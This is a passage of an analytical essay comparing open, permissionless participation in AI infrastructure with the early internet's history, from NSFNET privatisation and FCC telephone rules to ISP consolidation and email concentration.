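# Open, permissionless participation in AI infrastructure and the precedent of the early internet

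## What would it mean to take part in AI infrastructure without permission?

AI infrastructure is everything needed to get an answer from an AI model: electricity, chips, data centres, the trained model and the software that runs it. A few firms control most of what the strongest models need. As the internet grew, by contrast, nobody owned the whole network, so anyone who followed its published technical rules could connect a machine, offer a service or start a business without asking permission. A system is permissionless if anyone who follows its published rules can take part without a gatekeeper's approval. The rules are an open protocol if anyone may implement them without a licence. Some investors, engineers and policy writers now want AI to work the same way.

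### The comparison as its advocates make it

Investors make the most confident case that open systems beat closed ones. *History Rhymes?*, a short post from the American venture capital firm Union Square Ventures (USV), describes a cycle in which a few companies control the early infrastructure of a new technology and keep users inside "walled gardens", closed services whose owner decides what is on offer. Open protocols then emerge from the bottom up, and the gardens "almost always lose". The post's examples are AOL, the online service of the 1990s, and the content menus that mobile carriers once put on their customers' phones. It argues that open systems win because more people can build on them, so more experiments happen, including ones that nobody planned. *'Open Agentic Commerce' and the end of ads*, from another investor, a16z crypto, argues that if the walled gardens had won, Facebook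 would have needed a distribution deal with AOL, and two students who wanted to index the web would have needed permission from CompuServe.

Both firms invest in technology, and USV says in the post that it is investing in this area. Two well-chosen cases are also a small sample. A later USV post, *The Rebel Alliance*, adds more examples: the personal computer broke up IBM's integrated mainframe business, the web broke up Microsoft's hold on the desktop, and the internet broke up the telephone companies' networks. But USV's examples can also be used against its argument. Microsoft built its own control on the personal computer that ended IBM's, and Google owns Android, which USV presents as the more open rival to Apple's phones.

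In the July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, argues that the internet stayed open because "specific people made specific decisions at critical moments", even though the telephone and computing companies of the time had every reason to want a closed network. Konwinski thinks that AI companies are now making different decisions, most of them well meant, which together lead to a "permissioned frontier" where researchers can reach the best systems only by joining one of a few private laboratories. He proposes a research commons well funded by public and philanthropic money. This would widen access considerably, but a commons for leading researchers would still have to decide who qualifies.

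Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) draws a warning from the same history. Today's large platforms grew by relying on open standards and open access to broadband, then used their size to close off data and distribution to later entrants, treating openness "as a ladder" to pull up behind them. This complicates the other two accounts, because closed businesses grew on top of the open protocols even though the engineers made the right decisions and the protocols won.

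### The layers of AI infrastructure

People who call AI open or closed are usually talking about one part of it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, divides AI into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, with each layer depending on the ones before it (Huang (2026), in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*). A division into six layers is better for questions about participation, because Huang's model layer combines making a model, the finished model and running it.

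| Layer | What happens there | What taking part would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Firms design and manufacture processors | Designing or making processors |
| Data centres and power | Operators house, cool, connect and power the chips | Adding a machine or a site to a shared pool |
| Training | Chips compute the numbers that make up a model | Giving computation, data or code to a training run |
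| Weights | The finished numbers sit in files | Downloading, studying, changing and passing on the files |
| Inference | Machines run the model to answer requests | Answering requests on one's own hardware |
| Applications and agents | Software puts the model to use, and agents carry out tasks with little supervision | Launching a service or an agent that others can reach |

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much neighbouring layers can differ in openness. The Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download the model, so the weights layer was open. Huang reports that the release brought more users to the application layer and raised demand for training, data centres, chips and energy. The chip layer, where Nvidia is the leading seller, gained customers but became no easier to enter.

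Openness at one layer can also have no effect if another layer is too expensive. *When Openness Fails* (2025) gives the example of a licence that lets anyone modify a model's weights when most individuals can't afford the computing power to do so. Conversely, contributors could pool their machines to train a model whose organiser then keeps the weights. For that reason, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies shared AI projects by the layer that people hold in common: data, compute (the processing power for training and running models), models, knowledge or energy.

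### How a model is trained and run

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of them. The formula takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model.

Training means adjusting the weights until the probabilities are good. A toy model that multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*, shows how this works. Suppose *w* is 2 and the right answer for an input of 2 is 6. The model gives 4, so its squared error is (4 − 6)² = 4, and the slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8. The negative slope means that a larger *w* would reduce the error, so the training program moves *w* a little way against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.4. The model now gives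 4.8, and the squared error has dropped to 1.44.

That was one gradient step. In a real model, the program calculates such a slope for every weight at once. Together, these slopes form the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error. The error measure is also different, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is about 2.3 if the model gave that token a 10% probability and about 0.7 if it gave it 50%. The program then repeats this process a very large number of times, each time with another batch of text.

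The first and usually largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the hardware at tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the report. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. A hundred thousand of these chips would need under twelve days if they never had to wait for one another, but in practice they do, since each step starts from the weights that the last one produced.

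Reinforcement learning is an important method for refining a model after pre-training. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can often check answers in mathematics and computer code directly.

Inference means running a finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the machine generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A dense model uses every weight for each token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights performs around 140 billion operations per token. At two bytes per weight, its files take up 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Newer "reasoning" models generate long intermediate steps before they answer, which requires even more computation.

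### Five kinds of stake

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that people who talked about "democratising" AI could mean spreading its use, development, profits or governance. Development can be split in two, because building on a model that somebody else made is different from supplying part of what makes it. That gives five kinds of stake: using AI, building on it, supplying it, earning from it and helping to govern it.

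People often take part in AI in some ways but not others. A chatbot subscriber only uses it. A software company that connects its product to OpenAI's models builds on them but has no say over them. When OpenAI changed the access points for GPT-3.5, hundreds of dependent applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings. Volunteers in Folding@home, a project that spreads scientific calculations over home computers, supply processing power. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* (Singh, Lu and colleagues) lists the lack of developed incentives among the limits of such projects. Somebody who buys crypto tokens, tradable digital units that some networks use to pay contributors and count votes, may earn and vote without ever running a machine for the network.

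Giving people more of one kind of stake in AI can mean giving them less of another. Seger and colleagues point out that if the public had a real say over AI, it might vote to restrict access to certain systems, and fewer people could then build on them. They therefore hold that wider access is not good in itself, and that governance has to settle the trade-offs among the other kinds of stake.

### Open, permissionless, decentralised

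Advocates tend to use these three words as if they were one, and they are not.

"Open" is the loosest of these terms. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) ranks its common meanings for models. The highest rank goes to systems whose makers publish everything needed to reproduce them, including the training data. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run, rank lower because their makers can keep the data to themselves. For blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers, openness may mean only that outsiders can read the records. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) calls a blockchain permissionless if anyone can join as a node (a participating machine) or as a validator (a participant that checks the work of others), and permissioned if a governing body must approve them first. The records are often public in both cases, so a ledger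 that anyone can read may still require approval to join.

"Decentralised" means that no single party can control or stop the whole system. It is a matter of degree, and the degree can differ between layers. Mark Nottingham, an engineer who works on internet standards, gives the example of the domain name system, the directory that turns names into network addresses (*Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*). Local servers look up names, and users can switch to other servers, but everyone has to share one list at the root, which one organisation coordinates. The internet therefore has a centre there even though it is permissionless. Nottingham also warns that efforts to decentralise a function often move control elsewhere, such as into its governance or the software that everyone runs.

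Anyone can run OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models without its approval, but OpenAI alone decided how to train them and will decide whether they have successors. *Agora* (2026), which has "permissionless" in its title, presents almost the opposite case. It describes a design for training a model over the internet with no leader among the machines while they train. Before a machine can train, however, a component named the Authorizer screens it and may hold it in a queue, since "participation cannot be unconditional". Testing every applicant against a published standard would fit the definition of permissionless, but the paper also gives the Authorizer discretion over the size and make-up of the group, which looks more like gatekeeping.

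### Three tests

Labels settle little, then, and it is more useful to put three questions to any system that calls itself open.

A system can let anyone join without using everyone's work. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), a training run open to anyone, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates at each step, and the system used updates from an average of 16.9. It excluded the rest because they failed checks or appeared to be of poor quality. Some filtering is surely necessary, so the important questions are whether its rules are public and who applies them.

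**Who receives the value?** Value may be money, crypto tokens or the finished weights. David and Daniil Liberman created Gonka, a network for inference on contributed hardware. They want people to join "as a contributor, not a customer" (Liberman and Liberman, 2026, *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI*). They have an obvious interest in this idea, and it doesn't specify how much of the income goes to contributors and how much to founders, early investors and chipmakers.

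**Who can change the rules?** A company that owns a service can rewrite its terms overnight. On the internet, several bodies share the job. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) describes one organisation for technical standards and regional ones for number resources, joined by common protocols. Garrido-Merchán borrows a stricter standard from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems run by their users. It requires that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Few technical networks would clearly meet it. Downloadable weights offer a weaker protection, letting users who dislike a new version keep running the old one.

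### An early objection: computation is expensive

The comparison with the internet is weak on cost. A router forwards a packet, a small parcel of data, almost instantly and at tiny cost, so a network can afford to carry traffic for strangers. Training a model takes weeks of electricity and time on expensive chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. A protocol can make it easier for strangers to cooperate, but it doesn't lower the price of 10²⁶ operations, which somebody has to pay before there is a model to share.

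A great deal of hardware sits idle. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes to pool students' graphics cards, design studios' workstations at night and school computer labs outside lesson hours, so that the next compute centre "need not be a building but a protocol". The proposal is for inference, where it is most plausible because separate requests can go to separate machines. Liberman and Liberman say that an open network need not beat the largest cloud companies, only make them optional. A survey by the Decentralization Research Center, published in October 2026 and based on thirty-six interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, likewise found that the alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier.

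The same survey supports the rest of the objection. It found that working alternatives exist at the other layers, but that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated. Using idle graphics cards does not make chip manufacturing less concentrated, since their owners bought them from the same few chip companies.

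## How did the internet become open to anyone who wanted to connect?

The internet's protocols were open from the 1970s, when engineers could read the specifications and build equipment to match. But until the early 1990s, the US government agencies that paid for the main networks decided who could use them and for what. Konwinski argues that specific people kept the infrastructure permissionless, and names Vint Cerf, who helped develop the protocols, and Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the web. Their designs explain why anyone's service would work once they had a connection, but getting that connection depended on other people, many of them officials.

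### One message across two networks

Telephone networks in the 1960s reserved a path through their switches for the length of each call. Packet switching instead lets many users share the same lines. The sending computer splits data into packets and labels each with its destination address, and the packets can take different routes. This appealed to the US military because communications could continue after a line was cut, and because distant users could share computers, which were then very expensive (Greenstein, 2011, *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations*). The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), also wanted a network of networks so that otherwise incompatible computer systems could exchange data.

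The internet relies mainly on two protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) sets the format of packets and their addresses but doesn't guarantee delivery. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the two computers at the ends, where it keeps count of the data, detects gaps and resends missing pieces.

Suppose a student on a university's Ethernet, a common kind of local network, sends a 4,000-byte message to someone at a company whose network uses different technology. An Ethernet packet holds up to 1,500 bytes, and the TCP and IP labels typically take up 40 of them. TCP on the student's computer divides the message into pieces of 1,460, 1,460 and 1,080 bytes and records where each belongs. IP adds the addresses. At the edge of the university's network, a router removes the Ethernet wrapping, looks up the destination address in a table, wraps the packet in the next network's format and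 passes it on. If the second piece gets lost, the company's computer can acknowledge only the first 1,460 bytes, so the student's computer sends the second piece again. The company's computer then puts the pieces in order and hands the message to the mail program.

Routers could forward packets without identifying their contents as mail. Berners-Lee could therefore add the web with a server program at one end and a browser at the other, and no network operator had to change a router or approve the idea. A new way of handling telephone calls would usually have required the telephone company to alter its switches.

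### The end-to-end argument

Keeping the network this simple was a deliberate choice, and *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains the reasoning. It argues that some functions can work "completely and correctly" only with the help of the applications at the two ends, and that the network alone therefore can't fully provide them, though building them into it may sometimes improve performance.

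The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a program that must copy a file from one computer to another without damage. The network might lose or change some of the data, but the disk might also misread the file, the software might make a mistake while copying it, or either computer might crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would remove only the first of these dangers, so the program would still have to read the finished copy back from the second disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the file's contents) and compare it with the original's. That check will also catch the network's errors.

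Programmers at MIT assumed that their data was safe because their network checked each packet on every hop between gateways, the machines that joined its parts. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

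Saltzer and his co-authors thought that some reliability inside the network was worthwhile. If the network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives complete about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. How much reliability is needed depends on the application. Two people talking would rather miss a fragment of speech than wait for the network to resend it, whereas somebody recording a voice message would rather wait. Saltzer and his colleagues therefore conclude that the end-to-end argument is "not an absolute rule". Separating TCP from IP allowed for both kinds of application, since a voice program could use IP's addressing without TCP's retransmissions.

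The internet's openness to newcomers was partly a by-product of a design meant to survive failures and support varied uses. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* makes no argument about permission. It comes closest when it observes that designers often specify a network before they know what applications will use it, and so may be tempted to build in help that nobody needs. David Clark, who co-wrote that paper, listed the internet's original goals in a 1988 paper, *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*. Among the secondary goals, continuing to work after losing networks or gateways came first, supporting several types of service came second, and making it easy to attach a new computer came sixth out of seven. The design also could not make the owner of a network accept anybody's packets.

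### From contractors to customers

ARPA's own network, the ARPANET, began in 1969 and served the agency's contractors and other approved sites, for official government business. In 1979, the United States' approximately 120 university computer science departments had only 15 of the ARPANET's 61 sites. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, responded with CSNET, a network for computer scientists in universities, government and industry. Membership cost companies $30,000 a year and universities $5,000 or less. CSNET gave more people access, but its users were still researchers.

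The NSFNET followed in 1986, at first to connect five supercomputer centres. Dennis Jennings, who led the project, built a general-purpose network instead of one just for supercomputing, and he chose TCP/IP, the only suitable protocols at the time that no manufacturer owned. The NSF paid for a national backbone. Regional networks connected to the backbone, and campuses connected to the regional networks.

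Businesses could use the backbone only within limits. Its acceptable use policy of June 1992 allowed companies' research arms to use it when they engaged in "open scholarly communication and research", and added: "Use for other purposes is not acceptable" (NSFNET, 1992). Under these rules the legal database Lexis could serve law students over the backbone but not Apple's legal department. As an exception, Cerf persuaded the government in 1988 to let MCI Mail, a commercial email service, connect as an experiment, and CompuServe later got similar permission. The stated reason was to let researchers write to more people. Congress was developing its own policy during these years, but too slowly to keep up with the network, according to the history *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), so NSF officials settled much of the matter themselves.

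Their restrictions also created a market for networks without an acceptable use policy, which companies needed to do business online. New firms supplied them. Two founders of New York's nonprofit regional network started one of these firms, PSI, in 1989. In February 1991 PSI, UUNET and CERFnet agreed to link their networks at a Commercial Internet Exchange, or CIX, which let their customers reach one another without crossing the government's backbone. In testimony to Congress the following year, PSI described the exchange as a way to secure an "open and level playing field", and advertised unlimited email for an organisation at $25 a month.

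PSI had in mind its competitor ANS, a company that Merit, IBM and MCI had set up to operate the NSFNET backbone, which they ran under contract. ANS had a subsidiary that sold commercial access. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the other providers complained that ANS enforced the ban on commercial traffic over the backbone while selling commercial services itself, and ANS replied that the fees from businesses subsidised researchers. After both sides put their case to a House subcommittee in March 1992, they agreed to connect their networks on a trial basis.

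Congress changed the law that October with the *Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992*, which was mostly about training technicians at two-year colleges. Section 4 let the NSF support networks that people used "substantially" for purposes other than research and education, provided that the additional uses tended to make the networks better for research and education. This was narrower than a general right to trade online. More than a year later, the NSF's director of networking, Stephen Wolff (1993), told a mailing list that the focus was "still research and education" and that other uses had to "pay their way", in money or otherwise. The agency had not revised its policy, but it planned to stop running a network itself, which would make the policy irrelevant.

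Wolff had distinguished commercialisation from privatisation since at least 1990, when he spoke at a workshop on the subject. The RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical documents, issued a summary of the workshop that year. Commercialisation, in his terms, meant letting businesses use and supply the network, while privatisation meant that the federal government would stop providing or subsidising it. Merit Network's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019) describes how the network was privatised. The NSF asked for bids in 1993, and in early 1994 it chose Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore to provide access points where private networks could exchange traffic. It kept a separate high-speed network for research. At the access points, Wolff promised, "all packets and all providers are treated equally". The agency closed the old backbone at midnight on 30 April 1995, as NSF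 (1995) announced.

After that, a business that could pay a provider could connect for almost any lawful purpose. It still needed a provider to accept it, but it could choose among several. However, the NSF did not require the large private backbones to exchange traffic with smaller rivals on equal terms, which was one reason control later became concentrated again.

### What the government paid for

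Greenstein writes that the US government paid for much of the internet's research and development before the mid-1990s, first through the military and from 1986 largely through the NSF. It was also the main early customer. He describes the work as "collective invention", in which researchers at many universities and contractors regularly shared improvements and ARPA's programme managers arranged meetings to encourage them. The NSFNET programme cost over $200 million, and other public bodies, including state universities, probably spent more than $2 billion on networking in addition.

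Greenstein also sees a drawback in the early network's restrictions on users and uses, which cut short the exploration of what else it might do. The agencies that created the technology thus delayed many of the experiments for which people now admire it.

Public money also paid for software that others could copy. AT&T had developed the Unix operating system, but a 1956 antitrust settlement kept the company out of the computer business, and it licensed Unix cheaply to universities. The University of California, Berkeley produced its own version, and ARPA funded work to add TCP/IP, which was included in the 1983 release. Users still needed an AT&T licence for the underlying Unix code. In 1989 Berkeley released the networking code separately, and anyone could then use it in their products, including commercial ones, without paying AT&T or having to write TCP/IP from the specification.

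When someone asked Wolff in 1991 why anyone would need the NSFNET if all the regional networks joined commercial exchanges, he answered, "WE WOULDN'T." He added that some people called the government's role "pump-priming", and that it "seems to have worked" (Wolff, 1991).

### What the telephone rules prevented

Most households reached the early commercial internet over a telephone line, and the company that owned the line could have blocked them. AT&T had long forbidden customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. Thomas Carter sold a device, the Carterfone, that held a telephone handset against a two-way radio so that someone in the field could talk to a caller. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, ruled that customers could attach such devices if they did not harm the network. AT&T then required customers to use its own protective connector, until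 the FCC replaced that requirement in the 1970s with technical standards and a registration scheme. Companies could then make and sell modems, which turn computer data into sounds that a telephone line can carry, without AT&T's consent.

The FCC also held a series of proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries. The second, decided in 1980, separated "basic" services, which only carry information, from "enhanced" services, which process or store it. Telephone companies had to offer basic transmission to everyone on published terms. Enhanced services needed no licence from the FCC, and a large carrier that wanted to sell them had to buy transmission on the same terms as its rivals. The third inquiry, in 1986, relaxed the requirement for a separate subsidiary but kept safeguards against discrimination. Internet providers were treated as enhanced services and could lease lines from a telephone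 company that might have preferred to offer the service alone.

High prices could have kept newcomers off the internet almost as effectively as a ban. Long-distance companies paid local ones for each minute of a call, but the FCC exempted enhanced services from this charge in 1983. In the late 1980s it dropped a plan to end the exemption after computer users protested. Internet providers could therefore rent ordinary business lines at a monthly rate. Most American households paid nothing extra for longer local calls, so they could stay online for hours. At two cents a minute, 20 hours a month would have added $24 to the bill, more than many providers charged for internet access.

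### The rivals

TCP/IP had competitors with more money and more official support. In *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet*, Abbate recounts that computer makers and telecommunications carriers both tried to sell their own networks in the 1970s and 1980s, and that none came to dominate the market.

The most ambitious alternative was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards from the International Organization for Standardization. OSI was formally open, since national delegations negotiated the standards and no manufacturer owned them. European governments backed it, and from 1990 US federal agencies had to ask for it when they bought new networks. But the committees worked slowly and the standards were complicated. OSI's open process did not make up for the lack of usable software, and by the time working products arrived, many universities and companies were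 already running TCP/IP.

Unlike the early internet, commercial online services such as CompuServe and AOL had paying customers and a product that ordinary people could understand. They were the original walled gardens. Anyone offering a new service on one of them needed a deal with the company that ran the central computers, and could reach only that company's subscribers.

France tried something in between. In the early 1980s, its state telephone operator began giving households free Minitel terminals, small screens with keyboards that connected over the telephone line. By the early 1990s there were about six million terminals and more than 20,000 services. The operator ran the network and the billing, while outside firms ran most of the services, from train timetables to erotic chat, on their own computers. From 1984, a caller could dial a short number, type the name of a service and pay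 by the minute on the telephone bill. The operator kept a share of the revenue, roughly a third on the most popular tariff, and passed the rest to the firms.

In their history *Minitel: Welcome to the Internet* (2017), Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll use this record to dispute the idea that a centrally run network must stifle outsiders. They have a good case, because a small French firm could earn money from strangers on its first day without advertising or credit cards. The internet's protocols included no comparable way to get paid. Minitel was generous with one kind of stake, earnings, but stricter about who could supply a service. The operator had to approve providers, and at first it reserved the popular tariff for newspaper publishers, so some entrepreneurs founded newspapers to qualify. The technology was also hard for outsiders to change. The standard terminal showed text and coarse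 block graphics, and a provider that wanted to offer something better could not just send its customers new software, such as a browser, to display it.

### What makes a protocol succeed

In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), Thaler and Aboba (2008) tried to explain why some protocols succeed by comparing several against ten factors. One case compared IPv4, the version of IP on which the internet grew, with IPX, a rival protocol from the software company Novell.

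| Factor | Meaning | IPv4 | IPX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real need | Benefits outweigh the costs of adoption | Yes | Yes |
| Incremental deployment | Early adopters gain before everyone else joins | No | No |
| Open code | Working software is freely available | Yes | No |
| Freedom from restrictions | No legal or financial barrier to use | Yes | No |
| Open specification | Anyone can get the rules | Yes | No |
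| Open maintenance | Those affected can take part in revisions | Yes | No |
| Good technical design | Simple, modular, robust | Fair | Arguably better at first |
| Extensibility | New uses can be added | Yes | Yes |
| Room to grow | No hard limit near the planned size | Yes | Yes, arguably more |
| Security | Threats sufficiently reduced | No | No |

Thaler and Aboba rank meeting a real need and allowing incremental deployment as the most important factors in a protocol's initial success. Extensibility, scalability and security seem to matter less at the start than later, when a protocol may far outgrow its original purpose or scale. IPv4 could not be deployed incrementally, but the network was small enough for a "flag day", when everybody changes over at once. The ARPANET's was 1 January 1983. The difference between IPv4 and IPX was openness, above all the free Berkeley code.

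The web was easier to deploy. Anyone could set up a server without registering it, and early browsers could also read material on older systems, so they were useful before many websites existed. By contrast, WAP, a protocol for bringing online services to mobile phones around 2000, had high barriers to entry and failed. It carried patent royalties and a $27,000 entrance fee, and adding a new site often required the mobile operator's help. But openness did not always determine whether a technology spread. WEP, an early security system for wireless networks, spread widely because it met a need and had no competitor, even though it was partly proprietary and poorly designed.

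Thaler and Aboba wrote for the Internet Architecture Board, the committee that oversees the internet's technical development, so they were judging their own side's success. They also chose their cases after the outcomes were known, and a handful of cases can't show how much each factor contributed. To their credit, they found that good design, which their colleagues spend much of their time on, played only a small part in initial success.

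### Design, subsidy, regulation and luck

Because routers ignored the purpose of a packet, lifting the restriction on commercial use opened the network to every kind of business at once, including kinds nobody had thought of. Money and regulation could not have done this without that design. Greenstein similarly argues in *Commercialization of the Internet* (2000) that after privatisation, people adapted internet access to uses that no forecaster could have derived from its uses before 1992. The operator of a network like Minitel's would have had to approve many of those changes one at a time.

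But the ARPANET ran TCP/IP from 1983, and the general public couldn't connect until about a decade later. The design can't explain that delay or why it ended, and it couldn't have forced AT&T to accept modems or lease lines to competitors. Konwinski is right that particular decisions kept the internet open, but his two examples are both designers, and at least as much depended on Jennings, Wolff and a series of FCC commissioners. The advocates' usual story, in which open protocols emerge from below and defeat the incumbents, leaves out most of these people.

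The effect of subsidy is harder to judge, because nobody knows what private firms would have built without it. Firms did build packet networks, and Telenet began selling access to one in 1975, but they had less reason to pay for protocols that their competitors could use for free. Government support was not enough by itself, as OSI shows. The funding for TCP/IP paid for running code and a network with many users, whereas much of the official support for OSI took the form of standards and purchasing rules.

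Janet Abbate's *Privatizing the Internet* (2010) describes an NSF under pressure from three groups. Scientists wanted to keep the network for academic work, Al Gore and other politicians hoped for a national network that would serve research and education more widely, and companies wanted to sell access. Luck also played a significant part in the outcome, through events that none of these groups expected. Greenstein considers timing the NSF's great piece of luck, because the market for internet access opened just as the web was taking off. The first workshop on privatising the backbone met in March 1990, when the web was still a proposal at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where Berners-Lee worked. If the handover had come five years sooner, the new providers would have had little to sell except email, file transfer and discussion groups, and far fewer households would have wanted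 to buy access.

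## Who gained a stake in the internet, and where did control gather again?

Households that went online in the mid-1990s often bought their connection from a small local firm. Thousands of these firms opened within a few years, while other people built websites or wrote software for the network. Many of the small providers then disappeared, and a few large companies came to run much of the email, search, social networking and hosting that people still reach through the internet's open protocols.

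### Thousands of local providers

An internet service provider (ISP) needed a bank of modems, a server, a router and a connection to a larger network. Several hundred subscribers paying about $20 a month could support one site, according to *The Economic Geography of Internet Infrastructure in the United States* (Greenstein, 2004). People who sold or repaired computers already had most of the skills, so a computer shop in a small town could add internet access as a sideline. In 1996, the providers in counties with fewer than 50,000 people were overwhelmingly local or regional.

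One handbook listed 45 North American internet providers in 1992, and a trade magazine listed 4,167 in January 1998. Since short local calls were usually free, providers set up access numbers close to their customers. The United States had about 12,000 of these numbers in autumn 1996 and more than 65,000 two years later.

Shane Greenstein and Tom Downes worked out how many people could get online with a local call. In spring 1997, according to Greenstein's *Universal Service in the Digital Age*, just under three-quarters of Americans had easy access to an ISP. By 1998 more than 92% could reach seven or more ISPs, though the exact date is uncertain because *Universal Access and Local Commercial Internet Markets* (Downes and Greenstein, 2000) gives almost the same figure for autumn 1997. Rural customers had fewer services to choose from. In one survey, 12% of mainly rural ISPs offered anything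 faster than ordinary dial-up, compared with about 27% of small ISPs in a wider sample.

The market was also less equal than the number of firms suggests. By 2000 AOL, the largest ISP, served about half of online households, according to the NBER Reporter (2000). It had kept its walled garden and added the internet to it. Many enthusiasts thought this was risky, and CompuServe, Prodigy and Genie failed with similar strategies, according to *Economic Experiments and Neutrality in Internet Access* (Greenstein, 2007). USV's rule that walled gardens "almost always lose" fits those three, but it fits AOL only later, because AOL's garden was for several years the most popular way onto the open network.

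### Who got which stake

Of the five kinds of stake, use spread furthest. Soon after 2000, 54% of Americans were using the internet. Anyone with a computer and some skill could build on it. For example, a team of University of Illinois undergraduates wrote Mosaic, the browser that first brought the web to large numbers of non-technical people. Anyone who could afford the modems could supply access.

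Fewer people took part in governing the network. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols, lets anyone join its discussions as an individual and allows several layers of appeal. But taking part requires time, money and specialised knowledge, which, as Nottingham acknowledges, favours larger companies.

Shops that sold goods through websites and local ISPs gained a new source of income from the internet, but that did not give them a stake in the companies that grew most. CERN put the web's software in the public domain in 1993, so companies could build on it without owing Berners-Lee anything. Netscape, which made the leading commercial browser, sold shares to the public in August 1995, but the browser's users got none unless they bought them. TCP/IP let people start companies, but who owned those companies depended on ordinary company law and finance.

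The owners of local ISPs held equity, and many sold it. One count found 86 publicly known mergers between ISPs in 1999, 152 in 2000 and 81 in 2001, and many more went unpublicised.

### From dial-up to broadband

The trade magazine's list of American ISPs shrank from 4,511 in January 1999 to just over 2,500 in 2002. PSINet, which had argued before Congress that companies should compete on equal terms, went bankrupt after expanding too quickly. Fewer firms had a stake in the internet as suppliers, but Greenstein found no evidence that fewer places had service, so Americans kept their stake as users.

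Broadband then took much of the remaining dial-up business. By December 2004, 35.3 million American homes and small businesses had broadband, about a third of all internet subscribers, and the Cato Institute described dial-up ISPs as "decimated". A dial-up provider had needed only an ordinary phone call to reach a customer, but broadband runs over an upgraded telephone line or a television cable, and the owner of the wire controls the upgrade. To build its own wire, a rival has to dig up the street and pay for most of the work before it has any subscribers.

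Regulators could have made the owners share their networks, as they had with telephone lines. But in 2002 the Federal Communications Commission put cable internet in a category without that duty, and in 2005 it stopped requiring telephone companies to sell broadband transmission to competing ISPs. People still disagree about how to regulate these networks. *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation* (Hazlett and Caliskan, 2008) describes one part of the dispute, in which supporters of neutrality rules fear that network owners will shut out competitors, while opponents fear that the rules will discourage investment.

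Internet access became concentrated because the wires that carry it became more expensive to duplicate and easier for their owners to withhold from competitors. This required no change to TCP/IP, since a packet from a cable modem has the same format as one from a dial-up modem.

### Email stayed open and became concentrated

Email is a harder case for believers in open protocols, because anyone can still run a mail server and the hardware is cheap. When someone emails a bakery that has its own domain name, the sender's server looks up the domain's MX record, a public entry that names the server accepting its mail, and delivers the message there. The baker can point the record at a computer in the back room, a local hosting company or Google, and change it at any time.

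More and more organisations have moved their email to Google or Microsoft. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) followed 93,538 popular domains for four years. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) followed a larger list over a longer period.

| Measurement | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2017 | 26.2% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
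| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Berezin, 2016 | – | – | 44.6% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |

The figures for "own server" differ widely, partly because the studies used different methods. Liu and colleagues checked which company's machine answered. For example, one firm's record named a server at its own domain, but a Google machine responded. Berezin relies on the name in the record, so some outsourced mail can look self-run. The older data also come from a different list of popular sites. Both studies found the same trend.

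Email surveys that count domains give a family's domain the same weight as a university's. DNSArchive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) covers 30 million domains, popular or not, and finds about three-quarters of mail hosting outside Google and Microsoft. The report says this is probably because most of these domains belong to small businesses whose email came bundled with their website. It still concludes that the two companies dominate business mailboxes, which make up most of the total.

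The main cause was spam. SMTP, the protocol mail servers use to exchange messages, dates from 1982 and originally couldn't check who was sending. Anyone, including spammers, could relay mail through a server without permission, according to APNIC's *Not that simple* (2023).

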